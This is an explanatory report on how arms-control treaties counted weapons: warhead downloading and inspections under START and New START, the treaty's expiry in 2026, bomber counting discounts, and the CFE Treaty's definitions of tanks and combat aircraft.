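Under START, an existing missile's throw-weight could grow by no more than 21 percent, because its warhead number was fixed and a large increase would have left room for more warheads. A missile could qualify as a new type if its throw-weight had risen by at least 21 percent and the length of its first stage had changed by at least five percent, a much higher threshold than SALT II's five percent test. START did not limit accuracy.

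### Taking warheads off and putting them back

By 1990 both sides wanted to carry fewer warheads on some existing missiles, a practice called downloading, and to get credit for it. Downloading is risky because the missile keeps its full lifting power, so its owner can later put the warheads back, or "upload" them, without building anything a satellite would notice.

START let each side use downloading to lower its count by at most 1,250 warheads at any one time. The United States could download the Minuteman III and two other types of missile, and the Soviet Union could download the SS-N-18, a submarine missile, and two other types. Each side could remove at most four warheads per missile from its two other types, and at most 500 from those types in total. Neither side could download heavy ICBMs, so an SS-18 always counted as ten warheads.

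Some of the conditions made cheating easier to detect. A government had to keep ICBMs of the same type at separate bases if they carried different numbers of warheads, and it had to keep such submarine missiles in separate oceans. If every Minuteman III at a base was supposed to carry one warhead, an inspector who found three on any missile there had found a violation.

Other conditions made uploading slower. The United States had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles on every downloaded Minuteman III and fit a new one. For other missile types, a side had to do this only if it removed more than two warheads per missile. This safeguard had limits. The treaty never defined "reentry vehicle platform", so each government decided for itself what to destroy, and the treaty provided no way to verify the destruction.

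The Soviet Union had already downloaded the SS-N-18. The two governments had attributed seven warheads to the missile in 1987, but in late 1990 Soviet officials said that every SS-N-18 now carried three and that they had destroyed all the seven-warhead platforms. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter to the American secretary of state, James Baker. The negotiators listed the missile in the database with three warheads, but counted the four removed warheads per missile against the Soviet allowance of 1,250.

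Figures from 2020 show how much room for uploading a force can have. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) compares what American missiles carried with what they could carry:

| Missile | Average load | Maximum load | Force total if fully loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident D5 (280 on submarines) | about 4.2 | 8 | 2,240 |
| Minuteman III (400 in silos) | 1 | 3 | 1,200 |

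The missiles deployed at the time carried about 1,400 warheads, so fully loading the missiles would have more than doubled that number. The theoretical maximum for the whole force, including bombers, was 4,620.

Uploading is also cheap. The office estimated that the Defense Department could bring the force to 3,000 to 3,500 warheads for about $100 million by loading missiles and bombers more heavily. Reaching 3,000 by buying more submarines, missiles and bombers, with the loads on missiles unchanged, would cost $114 billion to $172 billion and take decades. Neither estimate includes the cost of making warheads, which the office put very roughly at $15 million to $20 million each if they needed new plutonium cores.

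The supply of warheads was one practical limit. A public estimate that the office cites put the US supply at 800 warheads for ICBMs and 1,920 for submarine missiles, fewer than the missiles had room for. A heavier load also shortens a missile's range, so submarines would have to patrol closer to their targets. And an ICBM in a silo at a known location is a more tempting target with three warheads than with one.

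Both sides of the American debate about extending New START cited uploading. Some opponents said that Russian ICBMs had more spare room than American ones, so Russia could expand faster, and that the treaty did not account for this. Some supporters agreed that Russia could expand faster, at least at first, and concluded that the United States should keep the limits. Soon after the treaty took effect, the Defense Department had judged that Russia could gain no significant military advantage even by cheating or breaking out of the treaty, mainly because some American missile submarines are always at sea.

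### Counting what each missile carries

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also set a limit of 800 on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers combined. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) explains that the 1,550 limit applied to the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber. The treaty did not limit throw-weight. An empty silo no longer counted as deployed but still counted towards the 800.

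The change in rules had a large effect on the totals. The Congressional Budget Office counted the American force of 2020 under four treaties:

| Treaty | How missiles counted | American warheads |
|---|---|---|
| START (1991) | Maximum for the type | 3,920 |
| START II (1993, never in force) | Maximum for the type, with more room for downloading | 2,760 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | No rule in the text; the United States counted warheads actually deployed | 1,962 |
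| New START (2010) | Warheads on each deployed missile | 1,467 |

The last two figures differ only because of bombers. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, called the new limits a steep cut from START's 6,000 warheads shortly before the two presidents signed the treaty in 2010. The ceiling fell by 74 percent. But when counted by START's rules, the American force of 2020 was only 35 percent below the old ceiling, and the rest of the apparent reduction came from counting differently.

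New START's count was more accurate, but outsiders could not calculate it. Under START, an analyst who knew how many missiles of each type the other side had deployed could calculate the official total using the number of warheads the data base attributed to each type. Inspectors opened missiles under START only to confirm that none carried more than its attributed number. Under New START, two identical missiles in neighbouring silos could carry different loads, and satellite images would not show which had more.

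New START therefore relied on declarations and on inspectors who could check them. Every missile had its own identifying number. Twice a year, each government reported its totals and the number of warheads on each type of missile or bomber. It also notified the other whenever it put a missile into a launcher or took one out. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) quotes Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's life.

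Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors chose a missile to check. The hosts then exposed its front end, with covers over the reentry vehicles to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

Even a few such checks can deter cheating. Suppose one missile in ten secretly carries extra warheads and inspectors choose missiles at random. Each check has only a 10 percent chance of finding one of these missiles, but ten checks have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one.

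Critics thought the new rule gave up an important restriction. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* points out that New START dropped START's limits on the number of warheads a missile could carry. A missile with one warhead and room for ten counted as ten under START, unless its owner had formally downloaded it, but as one under New START. The 800 limit, which was supposed to make a rapid build-up harder, restricted spare launchers but not spare room on missiles.

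The better rule therefore depends on whether a government worries more about the warheads its rival could launch now or those it could launch later. START's count overstated how many warheads could be launched on a given day, but it came closer to the number that could be launched after a few years of uploading. New START's count was close to the current number, at least for missiles, and gave both sides a reason to remove warheads, since each one removed lowered the total.

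### The end of inspections and of the treaty

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires, prompting fears of a new arms race*. The two governments extended the treaty by five years in 2021. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, though both governments said they were still observing the limits.

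For its last three years, New START had a precise limit that neither side could check directly. Losing inspections would have affected an attributed count less, because such a count depends mostly on the number and type of missiles.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump declined, calling the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said he wanted a new and better one. His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with Russia alone made no sense while China was building up its forces without limits. The Russian foreign ministry said neither party was bound any longer, even by the central limits.

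Two days later, in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Any such deal would have run out in August. That month, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), cited a source who said that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals.

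No treaty now limits how many long-range missiles or warheads the United States or Russia may deploy. Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

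## Why were bombers counted as carrying fewer weapons than they could?

New START counted the warheads on each missile but counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, even though a B-52 could carry 20. The negotiators knew that one was too low. Earlier treaties had also undercounted bomber weapons, mainly because the American government considered bombers less dangerous than missiles and had more bombers than the Soviet Union.

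SALT II and START had separate rules for penetrating bombers and cruise-missile carriers. A penetrating bomber flies into enemy territory and drops bombs or fires short-range missiles. A cruise-missile carrier can stay outside enemy air defences and release air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), winged guided missiles that fly the rest of the way to the target.

### One fleet under three treaties

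SALT II counted a bomber equipped for ALCMs with a range of more than 600 kilometres as one unit under the ceiling of 1,320, which also covered launchers of MIRVed missiles. A bomber with 20 cruise missiles therefore counted the same as an SS-18 with ten warheads. A penetrating bomber counted only towards the overall ceiling of 2,400.

SALT II also limited each side's ALCM bombers to an average of 28 cruise missiles, and no bomber of an existing type could be equipped for more than 20. Under a type rule, each bomber counted toward the average as carrying the largest load for which any bomber of its type was equipped. The gap between the ceilings of 1,200 and 1,320 left room for 120 ALCM bombers, which could carry 2,400 cruise missiles if they were existing types, or 3,360 if a government built larger carriers.

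START counted warheads, so its negotiators had to decide how many to count for each bomber. *U.S. Strategic Forces Under the Prospective START Treaty* (Scouras, 1991), a RAND study for the US Air Force, reports that the Soviet side wanted to count the most air-launched cruise missiles a bomber was equipped to carry. The American side wanted to count ten, whatever the load. Scouras suggested a compromise of ten to twelve, with a maximum load of about 20.

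The final text of START came close to that. Each American ALCM bomber counted as ten warheads but could be equipped for up to 20 ALCMs, and each Soviet one counted as eight but could be equipped for up to 16. These discounts applied only to the first 150 American and first 180 Soviet ALCM bombers. Any further ALCM bomber counted as the full number of ALCMs its type and variant was equipped for. A penetrating bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. START also banned ALCMs with more than one nuclear weapon, which would have been an easy way to evade the limit on loads.

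The *New START Treaty* dropped the distinction between cruise-missile carriers and penetrating bombers.

Suppose the United States has 100 bombers, each equipped for 20 cruise missiles. The fleet has room for 2,000 weapons, but the three treaties count it very differently:

| Treaty | How the fleet counts | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 100 units | 1,320 | 7.6% |
| START | 1,000 warheads | 6,000 | 16.7% |
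| New START | 100 warheads | 1,550 | 6.5% |

New START discounted bombers much more heavily relative to missiles than SALT II did, although the two treaties' figures look alike. A missile with ten warheads counted as much as one bomber under SALT II and as much as ten under New START, even though ten bombers had room for 200 weapons.

### Telling one bomber from another

The SALT II and START rules worked only if each side could tell the other's ALCM bombers from the rest. SALT II relied on "functionally related observable differences", features visible by satellite that showed whether an aircraft could perform a particular mission, so a different coat of paint would not have been enough. The standard was lower for bomber types already in service, for which any externally visible difference could separate ALCM carriers from other bombers.

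SALT II treated some aircraft as special cases. The Soviet Union was using 31 old Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and it promised to alter them visibly within six months of the treaty's entry into force to show that they could no longer serve as bombers. The treaty never entered into force, so the deadline never came. The negotiators agreed that the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, was a different type from the heavy bombers and did not count.

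START also restricted where bombers could be based. ALCM carriers, other nuclear bombers and conventional bombers had to be kept at separate bases, and neither side could store long-range nuclear ALCMs at bases for the other two groups. A side that converted an ALCM carrier to another role could not convert it back.

### Reasons for the discount

The United States officially argued that bombers are poorly suited to a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets and can be called back. *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) makes this argument and quotes the former diplomat Steven Pifer as saying that the United States had sought preferential treatment for bombers for some 40 years. In the START talks, American negotiators also argued that Soviet air defences, which the treaty did not limit, would stop some of the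 bombers' weapons.

SALT II supports the argument about speed. If an aircraft carried long-range ballistic missiles, which reach their targets much faster than cruise missiles, the treaty applied no discount and counted every missile the aircraft was equipped to carry.

Inspection was another reason. By 2010 neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers. Arms-control analyst Tom Collina, also quoted by the Center, said that inspectors could look inside a missile but would find no weapons in a bomber, so the negotiators had to pick an arbitrary number. One warhead per bomber is too high if only loaded weapons count as deployed, and usually too low if weapons stored at the bomber's base count as well.

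The difficulty of inspection does not fully explain the discount. START counted bombers beyond the first 150 or 180 at their full loads, so the negotiators evidently thought they could determine how many ALCMs a bomber was equipped to carry. According to the Center, the United States wanted the New START talks to produce a system for counting and verifying the actual weapons at bomber bases, but Russia refused. The Center does not know why. Russia may not have wanted inspectors at those bases, or it may have wanted to keep its practice under the 2002 Moscow Treaty of not treating weapons stored there as deployed.

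Military and national interests also played a part. Norris and Cochran argued in 1990 that negotiators had exempted weapons under pressure from their own armed services and civilian agencies, and that the exemptions had protected military programmes. They called "alleged verification difficulties" the main excuse for counting all the bombs on a bomber as one. Scouras, who supported the B-2 stealth bomber, warned that cancelling it could destroy the military support that START needed. A low count for bombers also favoured the United States, which had the larger bomber force.

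### How many weapons the count left out

Politicians and journalists often said that START would cut strategic arsenals by 50 percent, but Norris and Cochran projected that the combined total would fall from 23,300 warheads to 16,000, or about 31 percent. The United States could keep all 1,600 operational air-launched cruise missiles on 95 bombers and count them as 950 warheads. Norris and Cochran wanted the next treaty to count every bomb and missile without a discount.

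The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* (1990) reached a similar result for the American force. It projected that available warheads would fall by about 25 percent and attributed the difference from the advertised 50 percent to the counting rules. Part of the difference came from an American proposal, which the office assumed would succeed, to exclude from the count 72 missile tubes on submarines undergoing overhaul.

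After the two countries signed the treaty, the office's director, Reischauer (1991), told the Senate that the limit of 6,000 would allow the United States more than 10,000 actual strategic warheads. He estimated that the force would fall from 12,900 to 10,500, a cut of 19 percent. The administration already planned to cut the force to 11,500, so the treaty itself required cutting only about 1,000 more.

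A similar argument followed New START. The State Department fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* describes the new ceiling as 30 percent below the limit in the Moscow Treaty. Ford (2010), in *The "New START" Agreement*, replied that the number of deployed warheads might not fall at all. The United States had 60 nuclear bombers, which counted as one warhead each but could carry 1,136 in total. Even with only one warhead on each of its 786 long-range missiles, it could have 1,922 warheads ready for use.

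Ford's example exceeds New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side, but a force within that limit could have an even larger gap between its actual and counted warheads. The United States could deploy 60 bombers, which would count as 60 warheads, and put 1,490 warheads on up to 640 missiles. If it then filled the bombers, it would have 2,626 warheads but be counted as having 1,550.

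Ford, a former American arms-control official, objected to the publicity more than to the rule. He wrote that both sides could load many weapons onto their bombers and "the sky wouldn't fall". The Center also doubted that the rule could give either side a strategic advantage, and pointed out that any advantage would go to the United States, which had more nuclear bombers.

### A biased count as an incentive

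Defenders of the discount could accept the critics' arithmetic and still argue that the rule made the forces safer. Because a bomber weapon used up less of a government's allowance than a missile warhead, the government had a reason to keep more bombers and fewer missiles. START's limit of 4,900 missile warheads reinforced this incentive, because a side that wanted its full allowance of 6,000 had to use the other 1,100 for bombers.

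Scouras tested how strong the incentive was. For each type of weapon, he estimated how many warheads would reach their targets after a Soviet first strike for every warhead that counted under the treaty. A penetrating bomber with 16 weapons counted as one. He assumed that 90 percent of bombers would be available, that 30 percent of those would be on alert on an ordinary day, and that 80 percent of their weapons would work. If air defences stopped half the weapons, the result would be:

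16 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 1.7

The table applies his other assumptions in the same way, again with half of all bomber weapons getting through. It counts each ALCM bomber as ten weapons, as the United States proposed, and assumes an actual load of 20.

| Weapon | Ordinary day | Full alert |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM, launched before the attack arrives | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ICBM, launched after the attack | 0.09 | 0.09 |
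| Submarine missile | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| ALCM on a bomber | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Bomb or short-range missile on a penetrating bomber | 1.7 | 5.8 |

The discount favored penetrating bombers. By Scouras's estimate, they outperformed every other weapon on this measure if at least a quarter of their weapons could get through. ALCMs did worse than submarine missiles on an ordinary day, even if none were shot down, because so few bombers were on alert that a two-for-one discount couldn't make up the difference.

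The bias also had side effects that weaken the case that it made forces safer. Since every ALCM bomber counted as ten weapons, the rule encouraged putting as many missiles as possible on each aircraft. Scouras expected the Soviet rule to encourage the United States to spread its ALCMs over more bombers instead, with about ten on each. He also found that forces that used the bomber discount most tended to gain the most from going on full alert. This would give a government a reason to put its bombers on alert quickly in a crisis, which the other side might mistake for preparation to attack. Keeping more bombers on alert in peacetime would reduce the problem.

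### Did the discount change what governments built?

The discount affected planners' advice. Scouras recommended buying the B-2 partly because it would count as only one warhead. He also recommended keeping the B-1 as a penetrating bomber instead of turning it into an ALCM carrier. He designed one possible force of 290 bombers that would count as 1,100 warheads but carry 5,900. It relied on ALCM bombers with 30 missiles each, but START later limited them to 20. He also estimated that under the Soviet counting rule the United States would probably deploy about 1,000 fewer ALCMs than the 1,900 it was planning.

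Some decisions fit this advice. Norris and Cochran report that the Air Force once planned to deploy about 3,000 cruise missiles on B-52s and B-1s, but by 1990 no longer intended to put them on the B-1. They mention START's count for ALCM bombers as one constraint, along with the retirement of some B-52s and the transfer of others to conventional missions. Their account does not show how much the treaty contributed.

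Budgets had a larger effect on how many bombers the United States bought. In January 1990 the administration planned to buy 132 B-2s. By September 1991 it planned to buy 75, and Reischauer thought that both START and budget pressure might have contributed to the cuts in its nuclear plans. By 2000 the Air Force had 21. Each cancelled B-2 would have counted as only one of the 6,000 warheads the treaty allowed. START also left the United States a choice about the size of its bomber fleet. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office described three American forces that would comply with the treaty, with 229, 163 and 135 bombers.

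The number of nuclear bombers also fell steadily, though the discount may have slowed the decline. By the office's count, the United States had 283 B-1s and B-52s in 1990. It had 115 nuclear bombers in 2000, after the Air Force had moved the B-1s to conventional missions, and 60 in 2010 by Ford's count.

The count's influence on planning is clearest from a period when the Pentagon expected to lose the discount. START II, which never took effect, would have counted bombers at the number of nuclear weapons they were equipped to carry. The United States and Russia also discussed a START III with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* (2000) describes how Pentagon planners tried to fit the American force under that ceiling. They wanted to protect the submarines and ICBMs, so the B-52s became the main candidates for cuts.

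One option was to keep 75 B-52s but equip each for only six weapons, for a total of 450. That would also have limited the B-52 in conventional wars, because a bomber declared to carry six nuclear cruise missiles could carry only six conventional ones. START treated a long-range ALCM as nuclear if its type was first tested from a bomber by the end of 1988, and the Air Force's conventional cruise missile looked the same from the outside as the nuclear one. The United States could instead have counted 61 B-52s at eight weapons each and used the other 14 only for conventional missions. But it would have had to show that those 14 could not launch nuclear cruise missiles, and the changes needed to show this would also have stopped them from launching the conventional version.

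General Michael Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, told the Senate in May 2000 that his service needed "either counting-rule relief or reattribution" if the ceiling came down. The United States and Russia never concluded START III. In 2010, New START undercounted bombers' weapons by more than START had, although American negotiators had asked to count the actual weapons at bomber bases.

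## How did the treaty on conventional forces in Europe treat tanks and aircraft of unequal quality?

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) counted every weapon within a category as one, regardless of quality, so a tank built in 1955 used up as much of a country's allowance as one built in 1990. The members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the treaty in Paris in November 1990, after earlier talks on limiting troop numbers had failed.

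### Why the negotiators stopped counting soldiers

The earlier Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks ran in Vienna from 1973 to 1989. The two alliances wanted to reduce their troops in Central Europe to equal numbers, but they never agreed on how many were there. By Western estimates, the Warsaw Pact had about 150,000 more ground troops in the region than its governments admitted. Without an agreed starting figure, the alliances could not calculate how many soldiers each side had to withdraw.

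Which side was ahead also depended on which soldiers were counted. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988) cites a US Defense Department count of 6 million active personnel for the Warsaw Pact and 4.5 million for NATO, which covered every armed service but left out France and Spain. The paper also gives a comparison in which NATO was slightly ahead, with 2,385,000 soldiers to 2,292,000. That comparison counted only active ground troops, included France and Spain, and left out Pact forces not meant for Central Europe.

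The new talks opened in March 1989 and concentrated on the heavy equipment an army needs for a large attack. NATO still proposed a ceiling on American and Soviet troops stationed abroad in Europe, but the negotiators dropped it before the signing. According to *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, American negotiators feared that counting people could become impossible while armies were reorganising or growing quickly. The two sides also hadn't settled whether to include reservists, naval infantry and soldiers in transit. Both sides promised not to increase their peacetime forces while talks on personnel continued, and Germany promised to keep no more than 370,000 troops.

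For equipment, the treaty set equal ceilings for the two alliances in five categories, known as treaty-limited equipment. It covered the area between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. The holdings in this table are those the governments declared at the signing:

| Category | Ceiling per alliance | Ceiling for any one country | Warsaw Pact holdings | NATO holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
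| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

Some fact sheets give the ceiling for armoured combat vehicles as 36,000, but the treaty's text sets it at 30,000. Only the Soviet Union had forces large enough for the single-country ceilings to matter.

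The treaty also limited where the equipment could be and how ready it was. Each alliance could have at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units and had to store the rest. In the zone around Germany, where the two alliances faced each other, each could have only 7,500 tanks in active units. These rules made it harder to mass tanks for an attack, whatever their quality.

### What counted as a tank

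The treaty defined a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that could turn through a full circle. The definition also mentioned heavy firepower, mobility and protection, but set no figures for the last two.

Two vehicles could meet these conditions and perform very differently. Lippert (2024), in *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, compares the American M1A1 tank with a Soviet-designed T-72 that had thinner armour, a poorer targeting system and no thermal sights. The treaty counted each as one tank, although Lippert considers those differences decisive in the 1991 Gulf War.

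The definition closed some easy loopholes. "Unladen" weight excluded fuel, ammunition, the crew and removable reactive armour (explosive blocks that blunt an incoming round), so a government could not argue about how heavily it had loaded a vehicle. Any new wheeled vehicle that met the other conditions would also count as a tank, so a government could not avoid the definition by replacing tracks with wheels.

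Light tanks were harder to classify. *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Congressional Budget Office, 1990) reports that in early 1990 the Warsaw Pact wanted to count them towards the 20,000-tank limit, while NATO wanted to count only main battle tanks. The final treaty counted vehicles below the weight threshold for tanks as armoured combat vehicles if they weighed at least six tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres. Each alliance could have only 1,500 of these "heavy armament combat vehicles", so a 16-tonne tank built to avoid the tank limit would have been subject to a much lower one.

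The other armoured combat vehicles were infantry carriers. Armoured personnel carriers usually have only a machine gun or similar weapon, while infantry fighting vehicles have a cannon of at least 20 millimetres. Each alliance could have 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, of which at most 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament vehicles. This sub-ceiling accounted crudely for quality by stopping an alliance from filling the whole category with its better-armed vehicles.

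Armies also build other vehicles on the chassis of personnel carriers. The treaty called some of these vehicles "look-alikes" and did not count them if they had no cannon of 20 millimetres or more and could not carry an infantry squad. Governments still had to report them. *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* finds 21 types based on the American M-113 alone.

The negotiators supplemented the treaty's definitions with a list that named the models already in service. The list included 24 types of tank and more than 100 types of artillery, and had over 240 types across all five weapon categories.

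### The argument over aircraft

NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could deliver munitions. The Warsaw Pact wanted to classify aircraft by mission and leave out interceptors, which defend a country's own airspace, and combat aircraft used for training. It argued that these aircraft did not support ground forces in an attack.

The definition of a combat aircraft would have decided which side had to disarm. NATO estimated that the Warsaw Pact had 12,592 combat aircraft and NATO had 6,706. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the Pact's total included more than 4,000 trainers and about 1,800 interceptors. Excluding them would have left the Pact with fewer than 6,800 aircraft, almost the same number as NATO, without it having to destroy any.

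NATO negotiators also feared that exempting aircraft by mission would create a loophole. The Soviet Union had already reassigned about 500 land-based aircraft to naval units and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. It wanted to keep these aircraft as a counterweight to NATO's aircraft carriers, which the treaty did not limit. NATO negotiators replied that a fighter with naval insignia could still be used in an offensive.

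The dispute nearly kept aircraft out of the treaty. In September 1990 Secretary of State James Baker said publicly that aircraft might have to wait for a later agreement. He and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze then settled on a limit of 5,150 aircraft for any one country, which met the Soviet high command's minimum demand. The ceiling of 6,800 per alliance was well above the 5,700 that NATO had proposed, and also above the number of aircraft NATO already had.

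In return, the treaty counted interceptors and used a definition close to NATO's. It excluded aircraft for basic flight training, and a government could also exclude up to 550 combat-capable trainers by removing their weapon systems. A separate political declaration covered land-based naval aircraft, allowing each alliance 430 and any one country 400. The Soviet Union could thus keep 5,550 combat aircraft in the area, but it could no longer avoid the limits by moving more aircraft to its navy.

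### Would weighted scores have been fairer?

Military analysts already had a way to account for quality. The US Army's method used weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values (WEI/WUV). The first number compared a weapon with others of its kind. An M60A1 tank scored 1.00, an improved M60A3 1.11, an M1 1.31 and an M1A1 1.34. The second number weighted each category by its importance in battle. In defensive operations, a tank was worth 94 and a rifle about 4.

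A division with 150 M60A3s and 150 M1s would therefore get this score for its tanks:

(150 × 1.11 + 150 × 1.31) × 94 = 34,122

With its other weapons included, the Congressional Budget Office's sample division scored 122,305 points. A standard US armoured division scored 130,458, so the sample division was worth 0.94 "armoured division equivalents".

These scores reduced the Warsaw Pact's measured lead. In Central Europe it could field 121 divisions to NATO's 72, a ratio of 1.7:1. In armoured division equivalents, the lead shrank to 75 to 49, or about 1.5:1, because NATO had larger divisions and generally better weapons. A similar method for aircraft reduced the Pact's lead across Europe from 1.9:1 to 1.6:1.

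Equal counts would therefore favour NATO. In the Congressional Budget Office's fuller study, *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, Lussier (1990) scored the forces that NATO's proposed treaty would allow and found that the two alliances would be about equal on the ground, but NATO would lead by about 1.4 to 1 in the air.

The Soviet Union could have asked for a weighted limit to correct this, but the two sides would then have had to agree on the weights. Changing a single weight can change which side is ahead. Suppose one side has 1,000 modern tanks and the other has 1,200 old ones. If a modern tank counts as 1.1 old ones, the side with the old tanks leads by 1,200 to 1,100. At the Army's value of 1.34 for the M1A1, the side with the modern tanks leads by 1,340 to 1,200.

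Trading one kind of weapon for another is harder still. As an example of a possible bargain, Lippert imagines Russia accepting a limit of 1,500 tanks and 200 combat aircraft in return for NATO accepting 700 tanks and 400 aircraft. If all tanks are equally good, and all aircraft too, the fairness of that bargain depends on how many tanks an aircraft is worth:

| Value of one aircraft | Russia's total, in tanks | NATO's total, in tanks | Result |
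|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tanks | 1,900 | 1,500 | Russia leads by 27% |
| 4 tanks | 2,300 | 2,300 | Equal |
| 8 tanks | 3,100 | 3,900 | NATO leads by 26% |

The Army had no objective way to choose such values, so it set its category weights by pooling the opinions of military experts. Its method also ignored training, supplies and terrain, and assumed that the thousandth tank added as much as the first. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, writes that the Defense Department gradually stopped using the scores officially because they were subjective, although an army staff college still published them for students in 1999.

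Lippert nevertheless thinks that a weighted system could help future negotiators. He gives a standard infantry soldier a value of one, scores each piece of equipment against that soldier, and then adjusts the totals:

T = E × (100 + Em − Es)/100 + P × (100 + Pm − Ps)/100

E is the combined score of the equipment and P is the number of personnel. Em and Pm are percentage bonuses for advantages such as good maintenance or training, while Es and Ps are deductions for weaknesses such as poor supply or low morale. T is the force's total.

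In his view, a simple count is quick and needs few subjective judgements, but it hides large differences in quality. A weighted score can handle vehicles that fit two categories, allow trades between different weapons, and change as technology improves. He intends his formula as a common basis for discussion, not a prediction of who would win a war. He concedes that one analyst might give Russia's T-14 tank 105 points and another 125, and that collecting the data would take a lot of work.

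Weighted scores have a serious weakness in a treaty, because every government has a reason to score its own weapons low and its rivals' high. The 22 countries that signed the CFE Treaty would have had to agree on values for more than 240 types of weapon, and on new values whenever a country upgraded one, for example with a better sight. Adjustments for morale and training would have been even harder to agree on, because inspectors can't measure morale. Weighted scores were more useful for deciding whether to accept a simple count, and NATO governments could use them to see that equal numbers would suit them.

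The Army's scores also show roughly how much the treaty's five categories left out. In the Congressional Budget Office's sample division, treaty-limited equipment accounts for about 68 percent of the points, and antitank weapons, which the treaty did not limit, account for another 21 percent. Leaving them out suited a treaty meant to prevent invasions, since antitank weapons mostly help the defender.

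### Exceptions and reassigned units

Article III, the treaty's main counting rule, covered everything in the five categories unless one of seven exceptions applied. A government could leave out weapons that were:

- still in manufacture
- used only for research and development
- in historical collections
- retired and awaiting disposal
- awaiting export
- crossing the area in no more than seven days
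- in the hands of internal security forces, if they were armoured combat vehicles or multi-purpose attack helicopters

A country's use of these exceptions had to match its normal practice. The American government's commentary on Article III gives the example of a country that had for years kept about 50 tanks for research and then declared 500. Other governments could object to the increase and ask for an explanation.

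The Soviet Union claimed a much larger exception that was not on the list. The figures it gave the other governments at the signing left out weapons belonging to several organisations, including naval infantry and coastal defence forces. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the dispute involved three divisions that the Soviet Union described as naval. The other 21 countries rejected the exception because Article III covered weapons in the area regardless of which force held them.

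Published figures for the missing equipment differ because they cover different forces. They can be reconciled from the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, an American commentary on the eventual settlement:

| Number of items | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| Over 6,000 | Everything the Soviet Union left out in November 1990 |
| Almost 5,500 | What it still left out after correcting its figures in February 1991 |
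| 3,738 | The part held by naval infantry and coastal defence forces |
| 1,701 | Personnel carriers held by the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated land-based nuclear missiles |

The correction included equipment held by a paramilitary training society and the tanks and artillery of internal security forces. The last two figures add up to 5,439, and Soviet civil defence units held the small remainder. In early 1991, the Congressional Budget Office used a figure of about 3,500, which was an estimate for the naval divisions before the settlement set exact numbers.

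### Equipment moved beyond the Urals

The Soviet Union moved a much larger quantity of equipment, more than 57,000 items, east of the Urals before the treaty was signed. The limits applied only west of the Urals, so it could avoid destroying a tank by moving it east in time. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) attributes the movement partly to cuts the Soviet Union had already announced, partly to agreements to withdraw from Eastern Europe, and partly to a wish to avoid the treaty's destruction requirements.

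The move broke no rule, but it greatly reduced how much equipment had to be destroyed under the treaty. In January 1990 the Congressional Budget Office had expected the Warsaw Pact to eliminate 37,300 tanks. By the signing, the Pact had to eliminate only 13,191. German unification accounts for a small part of the drop, because it moved 2,334 East German tanks to NATO's count. American officials had told the Senate committee to expect the Soviet Union to destroy about 100,000 items of all kinds, but the final requirement was about 23,000.

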